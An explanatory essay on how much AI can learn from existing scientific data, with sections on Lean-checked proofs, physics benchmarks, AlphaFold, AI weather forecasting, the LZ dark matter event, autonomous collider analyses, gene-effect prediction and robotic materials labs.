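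This answers the claim that such a model can't represent Newton's law, but the researchers supplied an important hint. They chose two positions because they already knew the form of the law, and two were sufficient because they gave every sun the same mass. They did not check whether their model would pass the original test of adapting to a new task. The difference still matters in practice because Newton's laws cover more cases. They apply to a spacecraft that fires its engine, while a model that only continues ellipses has no basis for predicting its path.

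### How much an ideal reasoner could infer

In the story *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people extract only a tiny part of the information in their observations. Stars begin to flicker in a code, at one bit a second, and take about a month and a half to transmit a picture of 4.2 million bits. Another picture arrives every ten years. The people in the story are much cleverer than we are, and within a few pictures they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

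Solomonoff induction, the ideal here, considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and favours shorter programs. A hypothesis k bits long starts with a weight of about 2^−k. Each new bit of data is expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so the hypothesis needs at least about k bits of data to become the most probable. The equations of general relativity probably fit into a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, and a photograph has millions, so the number of bits alone doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim. However, the program also has to describe the camera, the apple and a planet outside the picture, and many of the photograph's bits are redundant.

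Such a reasoner would have every theory, including general relativity, on its list before the first frame arrived. The test is whether the frames would favour general relativity over its rivals. Three frames give the apple's position at three moments, which is just enough to calculate one acceleration but not enough to tell whether the acceleration is constant.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal lists other explanations that fit equally well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an enormous unseen mass, so a reasoner that prefers simple theories would rank it lower. Testing the inverse-square law would require measuring gravity at different heights, but gravity weakens by only about three parts in ten million per metre of height, which is far too little for a webcam to detect.

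Filming two apples wouldn't help much. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their gravitational attraction is less than three trillionths of a newton, and each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (Titotal's figure is ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he used lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance enclosed against draughts. Titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

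Yudkowsky accepts that data has limits, writing that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. So infinite computing power wouldn't reveal how the two lamps are wired, and his argument doesn't require it to. He and titotal disagree about how close ordinary observations come to settling the questions people care about, and titotal has the better case for three frames of an apple.

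Missing information and limited computing power both restrict what AI can learn from existing data. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives an example of each. If someone with three siblings says only that the first is male and the second is female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. A map contains all the information needed to find the shortest route through 30 cities, but a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need over 100 trillion years to check them all. Better methods can overcome some computing limits. Programs have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of cities without checking every one.

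The time needed to decode artificial "alien" messages can vary widely, even when the data is already complete. One message, received from Mars orbit in May 2023, was a simple picture of five amino acids. The European Space Agency reports that a father and daughter decoded it in June 2024, after days of computer simulations. In an online contest inspired by Yudkowsky's story, readers took two days to reconstruct the short program that had generated a file of numbers. The organiser thought the task had been too easy, partly because the file contained the program's entire output, unlike measurements of a small part of a larger world.

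A real AI would also start with more than three frames, because it would already have learned from an archive that includes Cavendish's measurements and the eclipse photographs. Titotal agrees that an AI with the results of all the experiments behind modern physics could work out the laws far faster than people did, but says it couldn't do so without those experiments.

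## Fields learned from stored records or by computation

Gaps in existing data matter little in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without measuring anything. They have also mattered less in predicting protein shapes and the weather than in most sciences, because people had already collected measurements for decades. AI systems have matched or outperformed experts in these fields without running new experiments.

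### Mathematics and software

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where a formula called the zeta function equals zero lie on one line. This limits how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from mathematicians' estimates. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments and was far ahead of him by the end.

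The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules of logic from axioms or earlier results. For instance, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, and the kernel confirms that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). The kernel would reject any attempted proof that the sum of two odd numbers is odd.

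The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of proved theorems, certified the proof the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A kernel can't check whether a theorem's statement matches its name, so the communities compared Alpöge's statement with Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the two matched exactly, and that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Other checkers, written separately, also accepted the proof, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

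A reliable checker lets a system learn from its own attempts. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of some minor result in only one attempt out of 1,000. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^n

which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. The checker picks out the valid proofs, which developers can then use for reinforcement learning. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to find about five valid proofs among 5,000. If the attempts were drugs instead of proofs, finding the good ones could take 5,000 trials.

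These systems therefore learned from more than stored records. The mathematical literature supplied definitions, known theorems and many techniques, but not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Finding a proof by trial and error can take a lot of computation. Alpöge's work with AI produced over 250,000 pages, according to Mint. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, OpenAI solved another Millennium Problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and wrote out its results in Lean. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million for OpenAI's Millennium Problem work that month, which ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel.

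A kernel's check also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. The mathematician Daniel Litt said soon after the announcement that no human yet understood the Riemann proof, and Alpöge does not understand all of it either. Mathematicians are now trying to turn the code into shorter explanations.

Software offers similar feedback, because a computer can run a program and compare its output with the right answer, often within seconds. But passing tests is weaker evidence than a proof. A sorting program that passes ten tests may fail on the eleventh list, or may have stored the ten answers. For some programs, developers can also prove that the code meets its specification, which is what Microsoft originally built Lean for. Neither method can show that the specification describes what users wanted, which developers usually have to learn from the users.

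### Theoretical physics

Much of theoretical physics is calculating what follows from a known theory, and a computer can do most of that too. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists and gave them to AI agents. The agents could search the literature and write and run programs. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer.

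OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but in each case the error was in the expert's solution.

One problem involved a black hole in a four-dimensional model. A published paper had worked out a similar case in five dimensions. The agent had to adapt the equations, then write a program that could solve them despite points where they become infinite. An author of the paper needed about a day to do this. Two weaker agents found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

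Astra solved 46 problems without access to the web, although many depend on detailed formulas that a person would have to look up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They can't rule out that some answers had leaked, because some of the experts used AI tools to solve their own problems.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *PHYRD*. The five models they tested solved 49–68% of problems that asked for derivations of published results, and 19–74% when the researchers changed the theoretical conditions so that the published derivation no longer applied. Different models and problems may explain part of the contrast with *TheoPhysEval*. The grading also differed, since *PHYRD* scores the parts of a solution, while *TheoPhysEval* scores only the final answer, which can be right even if a step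 is missing.

A correct calculation also shows only what a theory implies, and physicists still have to test whether the theory is true. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors to publish their most important results instead of submitting them, so the test contains no breakthroughs, and they write that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The only problem that every agent failed was the reverse of the others. It gave them a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. They failed partly because of the wording, but the task resembles what a physicist does with new data, and the person who set it already knew the equation behind the curve.

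### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can observe these shapes but can't easily calculate them from physics, and measuring one in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, usually within minutes or hours.

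AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories have deposited measured structures since 1971. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 each, repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold's developers did not need their own laboratory because thousands of other people had already done the experiments.

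The second version of AlphaFold, from 2020, works in roughly four steps:

1. Search databases for related sequences, usually the same protein in other species.
2. Look for positions that change together. If a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one, a mutation that reverses one charge may weaken the protein unless the other charge reverses too. Positions that repeatedly change in pairs are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.
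3. Combine these clues with patterns learned from known structures, and predict where every atom goes.
4. During training, compare the prediction with the measured structure and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

The developers also used a form of distillation to get more out of the archive. An earlier version of the network predicted the unmeasured structures of about 350,000 sequences. The developers kept the parts predicted with confidence and trained the final network on these and on measured structures.

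In 2020, AlphaFold entered a contest that uses structures laboratories have solved but not yet published, so the answers are not in the training data. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

AlphaFold's weaknesses largely reflect what is missing from the archive of protein structures it learned from. Most structures in the archive show a protein held still, often in a crystal, but many proteins switch between shapes as they work. AlphaFold tends to return one of those shapes and doesn't show how the protein moves between them. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, but AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, sometimes predicts a fixed shape for them.

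Predictions also get worse when a protein has few known relatives, because there are few paired changes to find. Antibodies are difficult for a similar reason. An antibody and the virus it attaches to haven't evolved together long enough for their sequences to adjust to each other. A single mutation can make a protein fall apart, but it barely changes the sequence, so AlphaFold 2 often predicts nearly the same shape as before.

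Few sciences have an archive like structural biology's. *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026) describes most scientific data as scattered, in incompatible formats and without consistent notes on how people collected it, and proposes a shared data bank across the sciences. Structural biologists were ahead because they agreed on a common format early and journals came to require authors to deposit their structures. A shared bank could still only organise measurements that people have already made.

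### Weather

Weather forecasters have an even denser archive. ERA5, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reconstructs past weather over the whole globe. It combines old observations with a physics-based model, which fills in the places and times that nobody measured.

An AI weather model learns from the reconstruction much as a language model learns from text. Given the weather at one moment, it predicts the weather some hours later, and the training program compares the prediction with the reconstruction. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next input. ECMWF pretrained the second version of its AI ensemble on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then trained it further on the more recent analyses that its ordinary forecasts start from.

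At one every six hours, those 44 years contain only about 64,000 snapshots. But each snapshot covers the entire planet, and the same physics applies to air everywhere, so one snapshot provides thousands of examples.

Forecasters usually run an ensemble, which here means many forecasts of the same weather, to estimate how likely each outcome is. They score it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

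CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, x is the actual temperature, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score is thus the Brier score for "at most z degrees", added up over every possible z, and lower scores are better. If the temperature turns out to be 32°C, a forecast that was certain of 30°C scores 2, and one that gave equal chances to 30°C and 34°C scores 1.

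Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared temperature forecasts over land for 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, where lower is better) 25% lower than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which solves the equations of atmospheric motion. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based forecasts by 14%, which closed only part of the gap. For rain, Google reports that WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, scores up to 50% better than physics-based forecasts.

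The US National Hurricane Center uses Google DeepMind's model too. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The centre's forecasters still decide how to combine the models, because any one model's forecast can change wildly between runs.

### Weather more extreme than the records

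A heatwave that breaks the local record tests whether these models can go beyond their training data. Physics-based models have an advantage here because their equations don't change when the temperature passes a record.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts for 2020 wherever the temperature or wind broke the local record for that month. This included over 160,000 heat records, many from the same heatwaves. ECMWF's physics-based forecast was more accurate than the AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models underestimated the heat, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

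But those AI models each produced a single forecast, and their developers had trained them to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C. The best forecast by squared error is 37.8°C. If the temperature reaches 42°C, this forecast is 4.2 degrees too low, even if it was based on the correct probabilities. The physics-based forecast simulated one possible future instead of averaging over many, so it could reach extreme values more easily.

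*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tries to separate what a forecast predicts from how much information it contains by converting each single forecast into probabilities in the same way before scoring it. After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi, two of the AI models that had done badly, were more informative about extremes than the physics-based forecast in most settings.

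AI ensembles provide a more direct test because they give probabilities themselves. Two of the researchers behind the 2020 comparison told Physics World (2026) that they expected AI ensembles to have similar problems. Results since then mostly contradict that expectation. In the comparison by Wessel and colleagues, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2's ensemble. However, they defined records by the years up to 2017, and WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, so its training data may have included some equally hot days in the same places.

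In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using records from 1979 to 2021 and testing on 2022. They compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's, using a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the record and penalises false alarms. The table gives the range of improvement across the four AI ensembles.

| | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
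|---|---|---|
| Heat records | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| Cold records | 34–41% | 9–17% |

For wind records, three of the AI ensembles beat ECMWF's at both ranges and the fourth did worse. When the researchers treated ECMWF's own starting conditions, rather than ERA5, as the true weather, three of the four AI ensembles generally lost their advantage on heat just beyond the record.

There is less evidence for heat far beyond the record. Only 28 cases fell in the most extreme category, where the temperature exceeded the old record by more than twice the typical year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum. In forecasts made two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 55–62% better than ECMWF's ensemble, mainly because they gave fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than ECMWF's.

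Weather that breaks a local record may also resemble weather elsewhere in a model's training data. A temperature of 40°C broke records in London in 2022 but is common in Seville, and global training data includes many such days. These tests therefore show that AI can forecast weather that is unprecedented in one place, which is easier than forecasting weather unlike anything recorded anywhere.

Tropical cyclone forecasts show how errors in the archive can carry over to a model trained on it. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but underestimated their strongest winds. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and further training on more accurate ECMWF data had not removed the model's bias.

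### Why each forecast needs new observations

A model can learn how weather develops from archived records, but it needs current observations as the starting point for a forecast. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting conditions grow. If an error of 0.1 degrees doubled every two days, it would reach 3.2 degrees after ten days. Without new observations, the model's forecasts would soon be little more accurate than seasonal averages.

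Forecasters therefore begin by estimating the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that forecasters combine readings from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a recent short-range forecast. Most AI models have started from the same estimate, so they relied on a physics-based system for both their input and the reconstruction they trained on.

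ECMWF is testing a model trained only on observations. The model uses the latest 30 hours of observations to make a forecast, and the prototype can produce forecasts within minutes of new readings arriving. This removes the physics-based model from the process but makes the forecast depend even more directly on satellites and weather stations.

### What these fields have in common

In each of these fields, developers had either a way to check answers by computer or a dense archive of measured ones.

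| Field | Source of feedback | What people still had to measure or find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof checker | Nothing |
| Software | Running the program, or proving that it meets its specification | What users want, and how any connected equipment behaves |
| Theoretical physics | Algebra and numerical calculation | Whether the theory describes nature |
| Protein structure | Measured structures in the Protein Data Bank | The structures themselves, and the sequences of related proteins |
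| Weather | What happened next in the reconstructed past | Decades of past weather, and current conditions for every forecast |

The rules in these fields are also stable. A valid proof stays valid, and the physics of protein folding and air movement hasn't changed since people took the old measurements. Election forecasters also have records of past outcomes, but voters and parties change, so an old pattern may stop working.

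Protein and weather models also benefit because new cases mostly resemble recorded ones. Most proteins have known relatives, and most weather has occurred somewhere before. The models are less reliable when the resemblance is weaker, as with proteins that have few known relatives. Resemblance matters less in mathematics, because a proof checker can confirm an argument unlike any in the literature. Cell biologists and materials scientists often have neither a checker nor enough records of similar cases, so they have to run experiments.

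## Fields that need new experiments

Particle physicists have some of the largest data archives in science, but many of their open questions concern energies no machine has reached or events too rare for anyone to have recorded. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, collides particles at up to 13 trillion electronvolts. A theory that adds a particle too heavy to appear at that energy can agree with everything the LHC has measured. Swissinfo's *At CERN, AI will drive future discoveries* reports that CERN plans to replace the LHC with a new collider in the 2040s.

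Existing records also have gaps that nobody can fill later. The LHC produces 40 million collisions a second, more than any computer system could store, so a filter immediately selects which ones to keep. If nobody thought to look for a certain kind of particle, the filter may have discarded every collision that produced one.

### One unexplained event

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Astronomers infer it from its gravity, but nobody has detected it directly. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment (LZ) looks for it with 10 tonnes of liquid xenon, nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. If a dark matter particle hit a xenon nucleus, the nucleus would recoil, and the detector could measure the recoil's energy.

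In September 2026, physicists at the LZ dark matter experiment announced a single recoil that they have great difficulty explaining by known processes. They do not claim to have found dark matter, according to SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026). The Science and Technology Facilities Council's *UK-led analysis behind intriguing dark matter results* puts the chance that ordinary background would produce such a result at about 0.5%, or 2.6 sigma. Physicists require 5 sigma, about one in 3.5 million, to claim a discovery. The event reaches 3.4 sigma, about one in 3,000, under the theory that fits it best, but the team tested many theories, which made it more likely that one would fit a chance event.

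The recoil had an energy of about 248 thousand electronvolts (keV), which is surprisingly high. Di Mauro (2026), in *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge*, examines what could explain one high-energy recoil without many low-energy ones. One possibility is that the dark matter particle has to jump to a slightly heavier state when it hits the nucleus, which uses up energy. The slowest particle that can cause a recoil of energy E then has a speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, of

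v = (m × E/μ + δ) / √(2 × m × E)

Here m is the mass of the nucleus, δ is the energy the jump requires, and μ is the reduced mass (the product of the two particles' masses divided by their sum). The table applies this formula to a dark matter particle about 1,000 times as heavy as a proton, with and without the 297 keV jump that Di Mauro finds would fit.

| Recoil energy | Speed needed without a jump | Speed needed with a 297 keV jump |
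|---|---|---|
| 20 keV | 96 km/s | 1,370 km/s |
| 248 keV | 340 km/s | 700 km/s |

Dark matter held by our galaxy's gravity should pass the Earth at no more than about 800 km/s, so without the jump, low-energy recoils should be much more common than high-energy ones. With the jump, a 20 keV recoil is impossible, but a 248 keV one is barely possible.

Other explanations remain open. Di Mauro finds that some collisions without a jump could still explain the event if the force depends on the nucleus's spin. Other physicists suggest that cosmic rays hit dark matter particles and sped them up, or that the event involves disappearing neutrons. *Boosted or Inelastic?* (2026) and *The LZ event with a two-state dark matter halo* (2026) together list at least 19 papers about the event that appeared in September alone.

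An AI system could probably propose such theories faster than physicists do, but it couldn't choose between them from the existing data, because physicists designed them to fit the same event. The theories differ in their further predictions. Di Mauro's version, for example, predicts gamma rays of a particular energy, which telescopes could look for. Even the rate of such events is almost unknown. When an experiment has seen only one event, the true average for that much data could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 events. LZ is still running, and physicists will have to wait for more data.

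### Unexamined results in old data

The LZ event came from old data. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Detect a Mysterious Signal That Could Be Dark Matter* reports that the detector recorded it between March 2023 and April 2024. The team had already searched the same data for simpler signals, and found the event only when they extended the search to higher energies. Archives in physics and astronomy probably contain many more results that nobody has had time to look for, and AI agents have begun to find some.

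In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave Claude short instructions to measure something in public collider data. The data came from the LHC and from ALEPH, a detector at CERN's previous collider, which closed in 2000. The agents chose which collisions to use, wrote the code, estimated the uncertainties and drafted a report, while other agents reviewed each stage. A physicist stepped in only to approve the method before the agents looked at the full results. Each analysis took about 10 hours, whereas a physicist typically needs years.

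Most of the analyses repeated known measurements. Of nine results that the researchers could compare with published values, eight agreed to within two standard errors. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard errors too low because the agents had not fully corrected for how they selected collisions. Agreement can mean little when the uncertainty is large. The agents measured how often Higgs bosons decay into particles called taus, relative to what theory predicts, and got 1.20 ± 1.13. This agrees with the published value of 1.01 ± 0.41, but it is also consistent with no such decays.

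In one analysis, the agents used the ALEPH data to map the angles and momenta at which particles branch off inside a spray of debris from a collision. Moreno and colleagues believe nobody had measured this map, called the Lund plane, in collisions between electrons and positrons. The result came from data that had been available for decades, but the physicists chose the question and told the agents that the measurement would be the first of its kind.

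The archive limited the accuracy of this result. Physicists normally check a correction for the detector's flaws by repeating it with a different simulation of the collisions, but only one simulation with the full ALEPH detector survives in the data the agents had. The agents could therefore estimate the largest uncertainty, about 3%, only indirectly, and a more capable agent would have had the same problem.

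The agents also made mistakes that would have been easy to miss. In the first draft of the Lund plane report, they claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulation programs. They withdrew the claim after a reviewing agent found that they had handled the uncertainties too simply. Moreno and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem correctly but did not fix it.

Later models have done similar work under closer supervision. *AI-Assisted Analysis of CMS Open Data* (2026) describes how physicists used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to measure how often LHC collisions produce a particle called the J/psi. Across 39 measurements in proton collisions, the results matched the published values exactly on average, although individual results typically differed by about 20%.

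Telescope archives are easier to search, because an unusual object may be visible in a single image. Two researchers at the European Space Agency, David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez, had an AI tool examine about 100 million small images cut from 35 years of Hubble observations. In two days, it helped them find about 1,300 unusual objects, 800 of them new, according to Live Science's *Hundreds of new 'anomalies' in Hubble data defy explanation*. Several dozen fitted no existing category. *SNAD* (2026) reports that the unusual objects include 417 merging or interacting galaxies and 86 new candidate gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends light from objects behind them. It also warns that the most extreme objects in such searches are often camera faults or processing errors.

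People without training in astronomy can now search these archives too. Pavel Rabtsevich, a software developer, spent two weeks using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to search data from TESS, a NASA telescope used to find stars that dim when a planet passes in front of them. Cybernews' *Claude Code may have found a planet hiding in NASA's data* reports that one star dims by about 0.05% every 3.18 days. Rabtsevich found the dip in observations from 2025, then in others from 2020 and 2018.

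The fraction of a star's light that a planet blocks is the square of the planet's width relative to the star's. A dip of 0.05% means the planet is about 2.2% as wide as its star, or about 1.4 times as wide as the Earth. But two faint background stars that eclipse each other can cause the same dip. Rabtsevich's agents checked for this and other false alarms, but the planet remains unconfirmed, and NASA has scheduled new observations.

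### Predicting what a gene does

Cell biologists lack records of how cells respond to most changes. In a typical experiment, they switch off one gene and measure how active the others become. But people have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million pairs that could be switched off together, and the same change can have different effects in a liver cell and a nerve cell. Laboratories can measure only a tiny fraction of these combinations, so a model that predicted the rest would save an enormous amount of work.

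Several groups trained large neural networks to predict gene changes, some of them pretrained on measurements from millions of cells. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders reported in *Nature Methods* that such models did not yet outperform simple baselines. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) summarises the finding: a linear model fitted to the measured gene changes could match or beat the large models at predicting new changes.

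For pairs of genes, an even simpler baseline adds the two separate effects. Suppose switching off gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units, and switching off gene B raises it by 3. The baseline predicts a rise of 5 units when both are off. But if A and B are backups for each other, losing both might raise the activity by 20 units, which the baseline can't predict. Such interactions are often what biologists most want to find, but they are uncommon enough that addition scores well on average.

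Researchers disagree about whether these comparisons use the right score. *AmbiModBench* (2026) cites one paper arguing that deep-learning models beat uninformative baselines on well-calibrated measures, and another arguing that spurious correlation inflates performance. The problem arises because many gene changes set off much the same response, perhaps a reaction to stress in the cell. If that shared response accounts for 90% of the variation in gene activity, a program that always predicts the average response, whichever gene a biologist switches off, will have a correlation of about 0.95 with the real results.

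A score can instead measure whether a prediction resembles the effect of the right gene more than the effects of other genes. *STRAND* (2026) reports that a linear baseline scored 5.0 on such a test, no better than chance, while the paper's own deep-learning model scored 7.1 to 7.2. So the simple baselines succeed partly because other scores reward predicting the shared response. But a large model that beats chance can still be a poor guide to which experiments a laboratory can skip.

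Results since then have been mixed. *OCCAM* (2026) introduces a model that did best in 8 of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only 5 of 12 when simple baselines were included. It was better than any baseline at telling gene changes apart. In one cell type it scored 0.749, compared with 0.709 for copying the effects that the same gene change had in other cells. But when the researchers tested five deep-learning models on an unfamiliar cell line measured by a different method, the models' errors in predicting gene activity were 10 to 15 times those of a baseline that predicted no change.

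*The Delta Gap* (2026) helps distinguish the models' failures from gaps in the existing data. On a large public dataset, a trivial linear model again beat all the deep-learning models tested. The researchers also tried predicting the effects of a new gene change by copying the results of the most similar known ones. The correlation with the real effects was 0.211 when they chose the known changes using a model's own predictions, and 0.592 when they chose them using the real effects. The existing data therefore cont「ains useful precedents that current models fail to identify, and better models could make use of them. Even with perfect choices, copying known results fell well short of a correlation of 1, and new measurements are the surest way to improve on it.

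### Materials that exist only on paper

Materials scientists can calculate fairly well whether a crystal would be stable, but they have few records of how to make one, especially of failed attempts. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted that about 380,000 new crystals would be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was an attempt to make predicted materials more quickly. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how AI software planned each experiment from calculations and older literature, robots carried it out, and the software used the result to plan the next one. According to Chemistry World, the laboratory ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and reported making 41 of 58 target compounds.

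Critics soon concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The lab identified each powder by shining X-rays through it and comparing the resulting pattern with the one expected for the target. This can be misleading when two metals can swap places in a crystal. The predicted structure may have the metals in a regular arrangement, while the powder is a known compound in which they are mixed at random, and the two patterns can look almost the same. The software could therefore report success when the lab had made a compound already in the literature.

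In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues conceded part of this. They wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They checked the remaining 40 by hand and confirmed 36, but the X-ray data was inconclusive for the other four.

The laboratory was therefore good at making its targets, but it was less clear how many were discoveries. It ran about 360 experiments, or ten for each confirmed compound. At that pace, a single A-Lab would need almost 500 years to make all of GNoME's predicted crystals, even if none were harder to make than those it tried. After making a crystal, researchers would still need further measurements to learn whether it is useful in a battery or as a superconductor.

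Several companies are nevertheless building laboratories for AI. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab, founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI. The company raised $300 million to build laboratories where AI systems can run their own experiments and learn from them. A start-up called Petrichor is doing something similar for biology. Clark reports in the newsletter *Import AI* that an AI agent can describe an experiment to Petrichor in plain language and get the results back without a person relaying them.

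Such laboratories could produce records that scientific journals mostly leave out. *Who's Working On It?* argues that an AI needs both tidy tables of results and detailed sensor logs that show how real experiments go wrong and how people repair them. A laboratory that automatically records every attempt would collect these logs as it worked, and later models could learn from them as existing data.

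### How well AI chooses experiments

A laboratory of its own helps an AI system only if the system picks informative experiments. Suppose two theories predict results that differ by Δ, and each measurement has a random error of typical size σ. The number of measurements needed to tell the theories apart with a confidence of z sigma is roughly

n = (z × σ/Δ)²

If two theories predict 10.0 and 10.2 and each measurement has a typical error of 1, telling them apart with 3 sigma confidence takes 225 measurements. If the experimenter can find conditions in which they predict 10 and 11, the difference is five times larger and nine measurements are enough, 25 times fewer.

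*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) compared strategies for choosing experiments on several laboratory problems. On a task about variants of a nuclease, an enzyme that cuts DNA, its reference strategy met every target in 26 of 30 trials, and choosing at random did so in none. These counts exaggerate the benefit of choosing well, because the benchmark was designed to make simple strategies fail. Comparing the reference strategy with predictors that used no new experiments may be more informative. The best of these predictors scored 0.82 on the nuclease problem but only 0.04 on one about biosensors, while the reference strategy scored between 1.14 and 1.20 on both. How far existing data can replace experiments therefore varies greatly, even between problems in the same field.

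ARIA used simulated worlds to test whether AI agents can make such choices themselves. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (ARIA, 2026) describes Albert, a system in which one copy of a language model explores a world, another proposes theories, a third picks the most useful theory to test and a fourth runs the experiment. The worlds covered causal relationships, chemistry, ecology, genetics and physics. Each had three to six instruments and about five hidden rules unlike anything on Earth. Albert had up to 24 hours.

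OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics. These scores are generous because ARIA counted only the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules. With three runs, a model that solves a world 30% of the time would appear to solve it about 66% of the time. Both models are now several generations old.

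In another of ARIA's tests, each experiment had a cost, and the task was to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients. Letting Albert write its own optimisation programs, or keep notes on good strategies from earlier runs, helped surprisingly little. Albert sometimes spent much of its time debugging the programs.

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is closer to ordinary laboratory work and includes newer models. An agent has to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat, and how quickly it loses heat to the air. The agent receives the results of one heating experiment and may design four more, choosing how strongly and how long to heat the plate and where to put the thermometers. It also gets a simulator to fit to the results. For each property, it has to give a range that it is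 95% sure contains the true value.

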